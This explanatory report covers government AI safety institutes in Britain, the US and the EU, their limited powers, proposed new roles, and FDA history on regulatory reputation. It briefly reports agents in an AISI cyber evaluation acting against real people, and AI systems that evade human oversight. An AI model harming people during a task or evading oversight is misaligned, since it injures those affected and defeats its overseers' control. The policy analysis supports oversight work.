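# How government AI safety institutes may change roles, and what agency histories predict

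## What are AI safety institutes, and what can they do now?

An AI safety institute is a government body of technical staff that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten countries besides Britain that now have a similar body. Institute staff examine models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often before the public can use them, and tell the company and the government what they found.

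Most institutes have no legal power over AI companies. A company gives an institute access to an unreleased model by agreement and can withdraw it. This is voluntary access, as opposed to compelled access, which the law requires. Companies agree partly because the testers are skilled and find faults the companies would want to fix, and partly because the testers cannot fine them or delay a release. But some legislators now want someone in government who can do both, and the institutes already employ people who know how to run the tests. Governments may therefore ask institutes to penalize companies, which would remove one of the reasons companies give them access. Nobody yet knows whether an institute with such powers would still do good technical work, see models early and speak freely.

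The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared the British, American and Japanese institutes in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* and found that they share three traits. They are technical bodies inside government. They have a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, but no general responsibility for AI in their country. They have no regulatory powers, meaning legal powers to demand information, set binding rules, approve or stop products, or impose penalties. Unlike these institutes, the European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, both tests models and enforces the law on their developers.

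IAPS also reported other analysts' criticism that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. Having no powers does not make an institute neutral, because it depends on companies for the models, which it needs most.

### One model, from offer to release

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can test new AI models before release if developers give it access. This practice dates from a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where developers agreed to submit new models to the institute, as Wired-Gov reported. The agreement had no legal force, and some developers did not keep to it. In 2024, a committee of MPs found that the institute could not get certain developers' models for testing before release, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. The MPs asked the next government to name the companies that refused, which was about the strongest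 sanction they could propose without a new law.

Coverage has since improved. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* includes a May 2026 exchange in which the government told Parliament that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies (the few that build the most capable models) before they released their models, and with Anthropic over its Mythos model in particular. However, "engaged" could mean anything from a full test to a few meetings.

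Once the institute has the model, its researchers run evaluations, which are sets of tasks that show what the model can do and how it behaves in areas where misuse would be most harmful, such as hacking, chemistry and biology. In a cyber evaluation, they may run the model as an agent, a program that plans and acts for hours with little human direction, and give it the tools a real attacker would have. They record which tasks the agent completes and how long those tasks would take a human expert. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament that this work had found that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. That rate is a little over fivefold growth in a year, so an institute that last saw a company's models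 a year ago knows rather little about its current ones.

Such tests carry their own risks. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI explained that it paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations after agents in one of them acted against real people in the summer of 2026, and that it had resumed most evaluation work by the start of October.

Companies, ministers and the public receive different amounts of the findings. The company hears about weaknesses while it can still fix them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Ministers get advice, and the public gets less information, usually later. AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of testing in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered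 by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The trade association techUK noted in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the report covered more than 30 models and presented aggregated results. It is therefore a guide to the whole field more than to any one company's product.

The company then decides whether to add safeguards, postpone the release or go ahead as planned. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that AISI "is not a regulator" and that a company cooperating by choice may still withhold a new model until its release, keep quiet about an incident, or do nothing when it and the government disagree about how safe a model is. Goodwill is least likely to solve the last problem, because the company can release a model even if AISI thinks it is too dangerous.

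So in Britain every step that involves the company depends on agreement. Ordinary law on contracts, confidentiality and computer misuse binds both sides, but no statute makes the company hand over the model, wait for the result or act on it. Testing in the United States also depends on voluntary agreements.

An institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation, but only after release, when the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download and run the model. The AI Security Institute compared open-weight models with closed ones on cyber tasks. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. An institute that tests a closed model before release therefore gives its government perhaps half a year's warning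 of what anyone will be able to download. This warning is a large part of the benefit of voluntary access, and a government would lose it if the companies stopped cooperating.

### The British institute

The British government founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

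AISI says it has over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They accepted lower pay than the private sector offers. The best available guide to the budget is ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, which puts the American institute's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. Adding the £500 million that ministers announced in the autumn 2026 Budget would overstate AISI's funding, because that money also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

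AISI has no legal existence apart from the government department that houses it, which was at first the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. There, a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet took responsibility for the institute, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The news site The Record noted that the change separated AI security work from the cyber policy brief for the first time. The move brought AISI much closer to the prime minister. But AISI has no statute of its own to protect it, and Burnham needed no Act of Parliament to move it.

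Ministers have considered such a statute. An earlier government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its *voluntary* work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The same government promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. It seems to have intended the institute to have a secure legal basis but no power over companies, with separate, enforceable rules for the companies themselves.

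No such law followed, and later answers were less encouraging. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that existing regulators were best placed to do it. Three months later a member of the Lords asked about "binding regulatory functions". Baroness Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, first expressed optimism about what AI would do for British people, then spoke of the institute's commitment to rigorous scientific research.

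AISI does not ask for powers either. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), its staff wrote that they wanted to help work out good practice that could later inform formal technical standards, not to mandate requirements for developers. Even after Burnham warned on 30 November 2026 that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

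### The American institute

The American institute is much smaller and has had more trouble. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

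It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last revised in September 2026, lists the agency's work in the field as research, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and putting good practice into use. NIST relies on persuasion for all of this work. Companies follow its guidance when they find it useful, or when a customer or another agency insists on it.

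In April 2026, according to ABC News, CAISI got a new director, whom the government fired within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. These troubles had little to do with CAISI's legal powers.

OpenAI urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and backing. Companies seldom lobby for better-funded inspectors. OpenAI may value competent government testers whatever their powers, or it may value CAISI's testers because they cannot punish it. If CAISI gained the power to fine companies, OpenAI would probably keep supporting it under the first explanation but not under the second.

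### A ladder of powers

Regulatory powers range from the right to ask a company for documents to the right to keep its product off the market. The table sorts these powers into five levels and lists an agency that already holds the power at each level.

| Rung | Power | A familiar agency that has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advise and publish | The US Geological Survey maps earthquake hazards and leaves building rules to others |
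| 2 | Compel access and incident reports | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena evidence after a plane crash |
| 3 | Set binding standards, or accredit testers | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for cars |
| 4 | Approve, delay or stop a model | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug |
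| 5 | Fine | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seeks money penalties from firms that mislead investors |

The rungs run roughly from gathering information to punishing, but not strictly from mild to severe. The fourth rung, also known as gatekeeping power, is the power to decide whether a company may sell or release a product. A company with a rival close behind might much prefer a fine to a three-month delay, so it may fear the fourth rung more than the fifth.

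An agency does not have to gain powers in a fixed order. The NTSB can demand evidence, but its safety recommendations are not binding. NHTSA writes standards and can fine carmakers that break them, but it does not approve new cars before they go on sale, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A legislature that wants AISI to see every new model can give it the right to demand them without giving it any other new powers. The legislature can also leave AISI as it is and give the stronger powers to a different body.

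AISI and CAISSI are both on the bottom rung, but an institute with no powers can still get a head of government to act if he is willing to listen. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, recently wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The same day, Burnham cited the growing risks in his call for an international agreement.

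CAISSI fills the lowest-level role less fully. It can still test and advise, but it has stopped publishing, and advice that only officials can read puts much less pressure on a company.

AISI also has some influence over standards, but no power to set them. Its work on best practice may be adopted into formal standards, which a regulator could one day make binding. Most of the missing powers that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified are stronger than influence over standards. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting, and any power to restrict or halt deployment.

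### Three outcomes to forecast

A forecast about an institute that gains powers must be testable. Three outcomes matter most, and each has a sign that outsiders can check.

**Technical credibility** is the belief, among people who understand the subject, that the institute's staff are competent and its results sound. It shows in whether people who are free to ignore the institute's work use it anyway. AISI is doing well by this measure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running evaluations. Good software is only part of credibility, and it would be stronger evidence if a company changed or postponed a model because of an AISI finding that the company's staff had first disputed.

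**Access** is what the institute gets to see, and how early. It can be measured by the share of leading companies' new models that reach the institute's testers before release, and the number of days they then have to work. Britain's access improved from the refusals of 2024 to the full coverage that ministers described in May 2026, but was interrupted for 17 days that autumn after the White House reportedly asked American companies to hold new models back. These measures don't show whether a company that delivers every model on time also discloses what its own engineers worry about. A legal right of access would be much better at getting the institute the models than at getting it that information.

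**Independence** is the institute's freedom to choose what it tests, reach its own conclusions and publish them without a minister or a company altering them. An institute shows it by publishing unwelcome findings when it chooses. CAISSI currently fails this test because it publishes no findings, and its officials now report informally to a White House office. AISI's independence is harder to judge. The November 2026 letter was blunt about the limits of current safety methods, but AISI published it the same afternoon Burnham asked it to, and the letter supported the case he was making that day. AISI's freedom to publish something that would embarrass him remains untested.

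## What new roles are being proposed or tried?

Proposals to change the institutes take four forms, which differ mainly in who could compel an AI company to act against its wishes. An institute could become the regulator, or it could keep testing models and advise a separate regulator. It could become part of the national security agencies or the head of government's office, advising people who already have power. Or it could write standards and decide which private firms are competent to test models against them.

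| Route | What the institute does | Who can punish or stop a company | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes the regulator | Tests models and enforces the rules | The institute | The EU's AI Office |
| Advises a regulator | Tests models and passes on what it finds | A separate regulator | None yet for advanced AI; several British proposals |
| Joins the centre of government | Tests models and briefs leaders | Ministers or the president, with whatever powers they have | AISI since July 2026 |
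| Sets standards | Writes the tests and accredits private testers | Nobody, unless a law makes the standards binding | The outside auditors that US companies have agreed to hire |

Real plans often mix these routes. AISI, for example, now works beside the prime minister and is also preparing international standards.

### The institute becomes the regulator

The campaign group ControlAI has proposed turning AISI into an independent regulator that would oversee developers and enforce safety standards. It points out that leading companies promised to restrict development if the risks became unacceptable, and that Peter Kyle said Labour would make such commitments mandatory. The commitments are still voluntary. AISI is an obvious candidate because a new body would have to recruit from the same small pool of testers, and probably from AISI itself.

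This plan would move AISI from the bottom rung of the ladder of powers to the third, where it could set binding standards. It would probably also give AISI the power to issue fines, the fifth rung, because a regulator needs some way to enforce its standards.

The main objection, from the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, is that regulating would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. The think tank agrees that AISI needs more independence, but wants it to be a non-regulatory body at arm's length from ministers. In that role, AISI would improve the science of evaluation, promote common international methods and support outside assessments of developers' safety practices.

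The European Union has come closest to building what ControlAI wants. Its Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The Act gives the European Commission power over the developers of these models, and the Commission exercises it through the AI Office.

Developers must generally keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Act places more duties on developers of the most powerful models, those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, which includes trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

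The Act gives the Commission and its AI Office these means of enforcement:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by sending an alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, and can demand access to the model, including its source code.
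3. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can be fined for refusing the AI Office access, giving it misleading information or ignoring its request to withdraw a model, even if the model turns out to be harmless. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

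These powers include compelled access (the second rung), stopping a model (the fourth) and fines (the fifth). The fourth rung also includes approval in advance, but the AI Office doesn't have that power, so a company can release a model in Europe without asking it first.

The AI Office's right of access also has a gap before a model's release, when AISI does its most useful work. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The AI Office can therefore require access mainly after release. AISI often gets access before release, though it has no power to require it.

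A code of practice narrows this gap for the companies that signed it. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025 as one way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with systemic-risk models promise to send the AI Office a safety report on each new model by the time they release it, with some room for delay. They also promise to report serious incidents involving their models quickly, and within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

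The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them, including by fines, began only on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office has few testers relative to its powers. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, but that included lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators, and the office also has to promote the use of AI in Europe. AISI has over 100 technical staff. To fill some of the gap, the Commission invited bids in 2025 for about €9 million of technical help with evaluating risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. The Commission's pay scales and hiring rules would make recruitment hard for any technical body, so the difference in staffing should not be blamed on the AI Office's legal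 powers.

Four months of enforcement is also too short to show how companies behave under these powers. The Commission opened its first formal case under another technology law, the Digital Services Act, against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. AI companies could release and replace several generations of models in that time, so the AI Office's power to demand information and restrict a model may matter more than its power to fine.

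### The institute advises a separate regulator

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies data and AI, wants a dedicated British regulator that would compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) that the group praised AISI's technical capacity but found it disconnected from regulatory action. If AISI finds that a model is dangerous, no authority is responsible for acting on it. Ritchie makes the same complaint in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, addressing people who think AISI already protects the public.

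The regulator proposed by the Ada Lovelace Institute would hold powers on the second and fourth rungs. AISI could stay on the bottom rung and supply the evidence.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, also called for a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Its chair, Alex Sobel, said the regulator should have "the teeth to ensure enforcement". But the committee's proposal is much broader. It wants rules for the whole supply chain, and Sobel stressed that people should know when AI is used in decisions about them. A regulator with that remit could spend most of its time on ordinary uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and relatively little on whether new models can design weapons.

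Britain has already planned and dropped a narrower law. Under Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, Labour intended to replace voluntary testing arrangements with legal duties. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* describes a pledge to make the leading developers release their safety data, which would have been a second-rung power. In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked about requiring independent safety assessments. Narayan, the AI minister, gave much the same answer as Feryal Clark had in 2025, that rules should mostly apply where people use AI. In his reply, posted on Parallel Parliament, he described AISI's job as gathering evidence about the risks to inform government decisions.

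The fullest case for new powers came on 18 November 2026 in *Guardrails for growth*, from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Several of the ten gaps it identified bear directly on an institute's work:

- No law gives the government access to models. Filling this gap would take a second-rung power.
- Nobody has to verify a company's claims about safety independently. A law could fill this gap with compelled access for government testers, or with accredited private testers on the third rung.
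- Companies need not produce evidence that a model is safe before they release it.
- The government has no power to restrict or halt deployment, which is a fourth-rung power.
- Controls on training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release are too weak.

The demand for evidence before release may be the most far-reaching of these. If a company must show that its model is safe, and someone outside the company decides whether the evidence is good enough, the requirement comes close to the FDA's approval of new drugs. The gap on internal use also matters more now that companies use their newest models to help build the next ones, because a regulator that could act only at release might miss the riskiest period.

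The committee's reasoning points towards a regulator separate from AISI, with AISI running the tests and the regulator issuing the orders. The committee credits AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants to protect and strengthen both. It also thinks the government must decide what risk is acceptable, accountable to Parliament and informed by research. If AISI could halt a release, that would put voluntary cooperation at risk and have scientists making a decision that the committee assigns to politicians.

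Besides a regulator, the committee called for a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, targeted rules for known risks, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. One reason for the convention is that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it could do much less about a model that a company trains and uses in California.

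Ministers have sounded less certain than the committees. Narayan (2026) wrote on 23 September to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He was more dismissive at the Labour Party conference. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports him saying that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a leading language model illegal. He saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in the article, thought this overstated the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains on unlicensed material, but that is far from a ban. Copyright law also does nothing about a dangerous model trained abroad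 and sold in Britain.

By 12 October Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". Ministers had in mind the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government would consider using the bill and the rules around it to deal with AI systems that evade human oversight. It would also look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The government had not settled the details.

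The bill already contains some firm powers. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would require organizations to report serious cyber-attacks within 24 hours, bring data centres and managed IT providers under the rules, and toughen fines. These powers are on the second and fifth rungs, but they mainly bind the organizations that run essential services. A hospital might have to report that an AI agent had broken into its systems, while the company that built the agent had no matching duty to report what it had seen in its own tests. Near-miss reports from developers would be much more useful to AISI, but the October plans left open whether developers would have to make them.

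A separate regulator might not keep AISI's relationship with companies intact, though supporters expect it to. If AISI had to give the regulator every finding, companies would have as much reason to hide problems from AISI as from the regulator. But the regulator might approve a model that government scientists knew to be dangerous if AISI could keep findings to itself. Any law that creates a regulator will have to specify which findings AISI must pass on, and the proposals address this question less than who should issue fines.

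### The institute joins the centre of government

AISI took this route when it moved to the Cabinet Office. It gained no legal powers, but it did gain Burnham's close attention. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that a letter from AISI had arrived the day before, and he read parts of it aloud. The letter warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham also said that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

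Speed is the best argument for putting an institute close to a leader. A regulator may need months to gather evidence and hear a company's reply, while a prime minister can act on a letter the next day. A body inside government can also work with the security services on threats officials can't discuss in public. The Cabinet Office said in October that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, were working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

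Burnham set out four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027:

1. People must be able to control AI, notice when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing the risks, perhaps by working inside the companies.
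4. AI should be a force for good, and developers should keep it out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

If governments turned these principles into law, openness and incident reporting would be second-rung powers. Independent checks would be on the second rung if government experts made them, and on the third if a public body accredited private experts to make them. The first principle calls for someone to step in but doesn't specify who, so it could mean anything from an engineer switching off a system to a government order. For now all four principles are requests, so Britain is still on the bottom rung.

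Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed his committee's report. Both cover transparency and verification, but the committee also listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment, which Burnham's principles don't clearly address. Byrne then asked whether the companies would go along, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the leading companies, including Anthropic, were worried about the pace and thought intervention was needed. If so, this is a good time to ask the companies for commitments and to write those commitments into law, since companies that want guardrails have less reason to oppose them.

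US leaders have intervened in AI without a regulator. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. This was a fourth-rung intervention, but the country's testing centre has no powers above the first rung. As the title suggests, the government had few options in between. A government that can order an independent test, or delay one risky feature, has less need to switch off a whole model.

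The White House has since tried to make testing more systematic. In August it finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not released it. Because the framework is voluntary, it stays on the bottom rung whatever it contains. Keeping it unpublished also removes much of its safety value, because outsiders cannot tell what a company agreed to or notice when it breaks the agreement.

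The main objection to this route is that an institute close to a leader depends on what that leader wants. Burnham wanted AISI's warning made public, but a successor might prefer to keep the next one private. Closeness can also involve an institute in relations between governments. AISI was testing the latest models again by 12 October, after what the Cabinet Office described as work with leading developers and the US government. AISI may no longer be able to get a model from a willing company if the US government objects.

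### The institute sets standards and private firms do the testing

Governments already use this arrangement for other technical products. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, accredits private laboratories to test cryptographic products (hardware and software that scramble data). A manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to test its product against a published standard. The laboratory sends the results to a programme that NIST runs with the Canadian government, whose officials decide whether to validate the product. Manufacturers have a strong reason to take part because American federal agencies must use validated products when they protect sensitive information with cryptography.

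An AI version could work similarly, with CAISI or AISI writing the tests and accrediting the testers. The institute would need fewer staff than if it tested every model itself, and it would not have to punish anyone. Accrediting testers is a third-rung power if the law requires companies to use them, but if their use is voluntary, the institute is still on the bottom rung.

This route can also be slow. Manufacturers in the cryptography programme have often waited more than a year for validation. That delay is a nuisance for makers of encryption chips, but it would be far too long for an AI model, which its developer may replace within months. Any useful scheme would have to approve testers in advance and let them work on each model as soon as it is ready.

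American policy has moved towards private auditors, though no law requires them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month later, so auditors may begin by checking each company against rules it wrote for itself.

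Londono (2026), of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, made the case for this approach in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He thinks the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a voluntary document from the White House and some of the leading companies, charts a path towards a standard for self-regulation and is in many ways a positive step, though it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Voluntary standards are quick to write and easy to change, which is an advantage when the product changes every few months, but they are also easy to abandon.

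A stronger version would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join it and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, while the SEC oversees it and approves most of its rules. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon converge on such a body for frontier AI, and argued that its success would depend on design choices being made at the time. Such a body would reach the third and fifth rungs. With industry money, it could also pay salaries closer to what AI companies offer, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do.

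The main objection is that a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor that wants to keep its clients has a reason to be lenient. Accreditation helps only if the public body checks the auditors' work and is willing to revoke some accreditations. That requires staff who can repeat a difficult test and recognize a bad one. The institute could hand over much of the routine testing to private firms, but it would still need staff as skilled as the firms' own.

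CAISI does not have the budget for that, and the main bill in Congress about its future would only partly change this. The bill, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the centre into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. It would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, double the centre's 2026 budget. That amount would be a ceiling, and Congress would still have to provide the funds each year.

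Obernolte himself called the amount insufficient. He proposed $100 million a year, slightly more than AISI's estimated budget, and then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher budget and promised to work on the number before the bill went further. In late June the bill was still waiting for a vote by the full House.

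The bill would give the centre a firmer legal basis than AISI has. A president could still neglect it, but abolishing it would take an act of Congress. The centre's powers would be no greater than AISI's. The debate that Roll Call described was about money and hiring, with no sign of a power to demand models or punish companies, and several other bills that the committee passed that day would create voluntary guidelines or programmes.

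That could matter more if Congress takes up a broader framework drafted by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would combine the centre's legal status with safety provisions for frontier models, and would also override many state AI laws. If Congress removed the states' rules without giving a federal body the power to enforce its own rules, American companies could have fewer binding obligations than they do now, even with a better-funded testing centre.

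## How does an agency earn a technical reputation, and what does the power to approve do to it?

Several of these plans would let a public body keep an AI model off the market. The FDA has held that power over new drugs since 1938, and the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter has spent decades studying how the agency gained and used it. He attributes both to reputation, meaning what an agency's audiences believe about its competence, results, fairness and values. An agency with a good reputation tends to get more power and more freedom in using it, but it also has more to lose when something goes visibly wrong.

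### Reputation and its audiences

Carpenter set out the theory in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a history of three American departments between 1862 and 1928. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture won the freedom to start programmes that Congress had not asked for and sometimes disliked. The Interior Department mostly did not, although it worked under the same Congresses and presidents. Carpenter argues that postal and agricultural officials had built up skills that were hard to find elsewhere, and had convinced many separate groups that they had these skills, including farmers, reformers, newspapers and members of both parties. A politician who overruled the officials had to answer to all of those groups. An agency admired by only one group was weaker, because it depended on that group.

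In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, Carpenter described four sides of an agency's reputation. The questions in the table follow *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The failures are invented examples for an AI safety institute.

| Side of reputation | What an audience asks | How an institute could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Does the agency have the knowledge and methods to get it right? | Outside researchers cannot reproduce its results |
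| Performative | Did it get it right? | A model it found harmless helps someone make a weapon |
| Procedural | Did it follow the accepted rules of law and science? | It tests one company harder than a rival and gives no reason |
| Moral | Does it care about the people it should protect? | It hides a danger to spare a minister |

A policy can help an agency's reputation with one group and hurt it with another. In the 1980s the FDA insisted that companies test AIDS drugs in controlled trials, in which some patients received a placebo. This protected its technical and procedural reputation among scientists. But many people with AIDS expected to die before the trials ended and thought the policy heartless, and in October 1988 about a thousand protesters surrounded the agency's headquarters. The FDA then gave patients earlier access to promising drugs and accepted less evidence at the time of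 approval.

Audiences also differ in what they can judge. Carpenter said in the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010) that the public trusts the FDA because people believe it has kept them safe and usually gets things right. Few of them could assess a clinical trial, so they go by results and by what they hear from doctors and scientists who can. An AI safety institute is in a similar position, since only a few thousand people could tell a good cyber evaluation from a bad one.

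Carpenter (2004) wrote in *Protection without Capture* that a good reputation can win an agency public support, persuade politicians to give it authority and discretion, protect it from political attacks, and help it recruit and keep good staff. Companies and judges also defer to an agency they think competent, so it can often get its way by giving advice. AISI already has some of these advantages without any legal power. It can recruit people who would earn more at AI companies, and the prime minister listens to it.

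Because reputation brings an agency so much, officials have a reason to protect it for its own sake. *Reputation and Power, a new theory of the FDA* (2010), a review on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes the book as starting from the idea that the FDA seeks to preserve and extend its reputation. An agency usually protects its reputation by doing good work, but it can also do so by avoiding the kinds of mistake that people notice.

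### How the FDA became a gatekeeper

Before 1938 the FDA mostly policed drugs already on sale. It could seize adulterated or mislabelled ones, but a company did not have to test a drug before selling it. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, a new drug against bacterial infections, in a toxic chemical related to antifreeze and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. The product killed 105 patients, many of them children. FDA inspectors could seize it only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

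A bill to replace the old law had been stuck in Congress for five years, and the deaths hastened its passage (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* identifies this as when the FDA began to change from a policing agency into one that oversaw the evaluation of new drugs.

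The FDA's power to approve drugs was weak, because a company could start selling if the agency did nothing for 60 days. The law also did not require proof that a drug worked, but FDA officials expected evidence of this when a new drug was for a deadly disease that doctors could already treat. They reasoned that a worthless drug was unsafe if a patient took it in place of a good one. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* describes this practice. The practice is a small example of what Carpenter means by autonomy, because the officials widened their own task and Congress let them.

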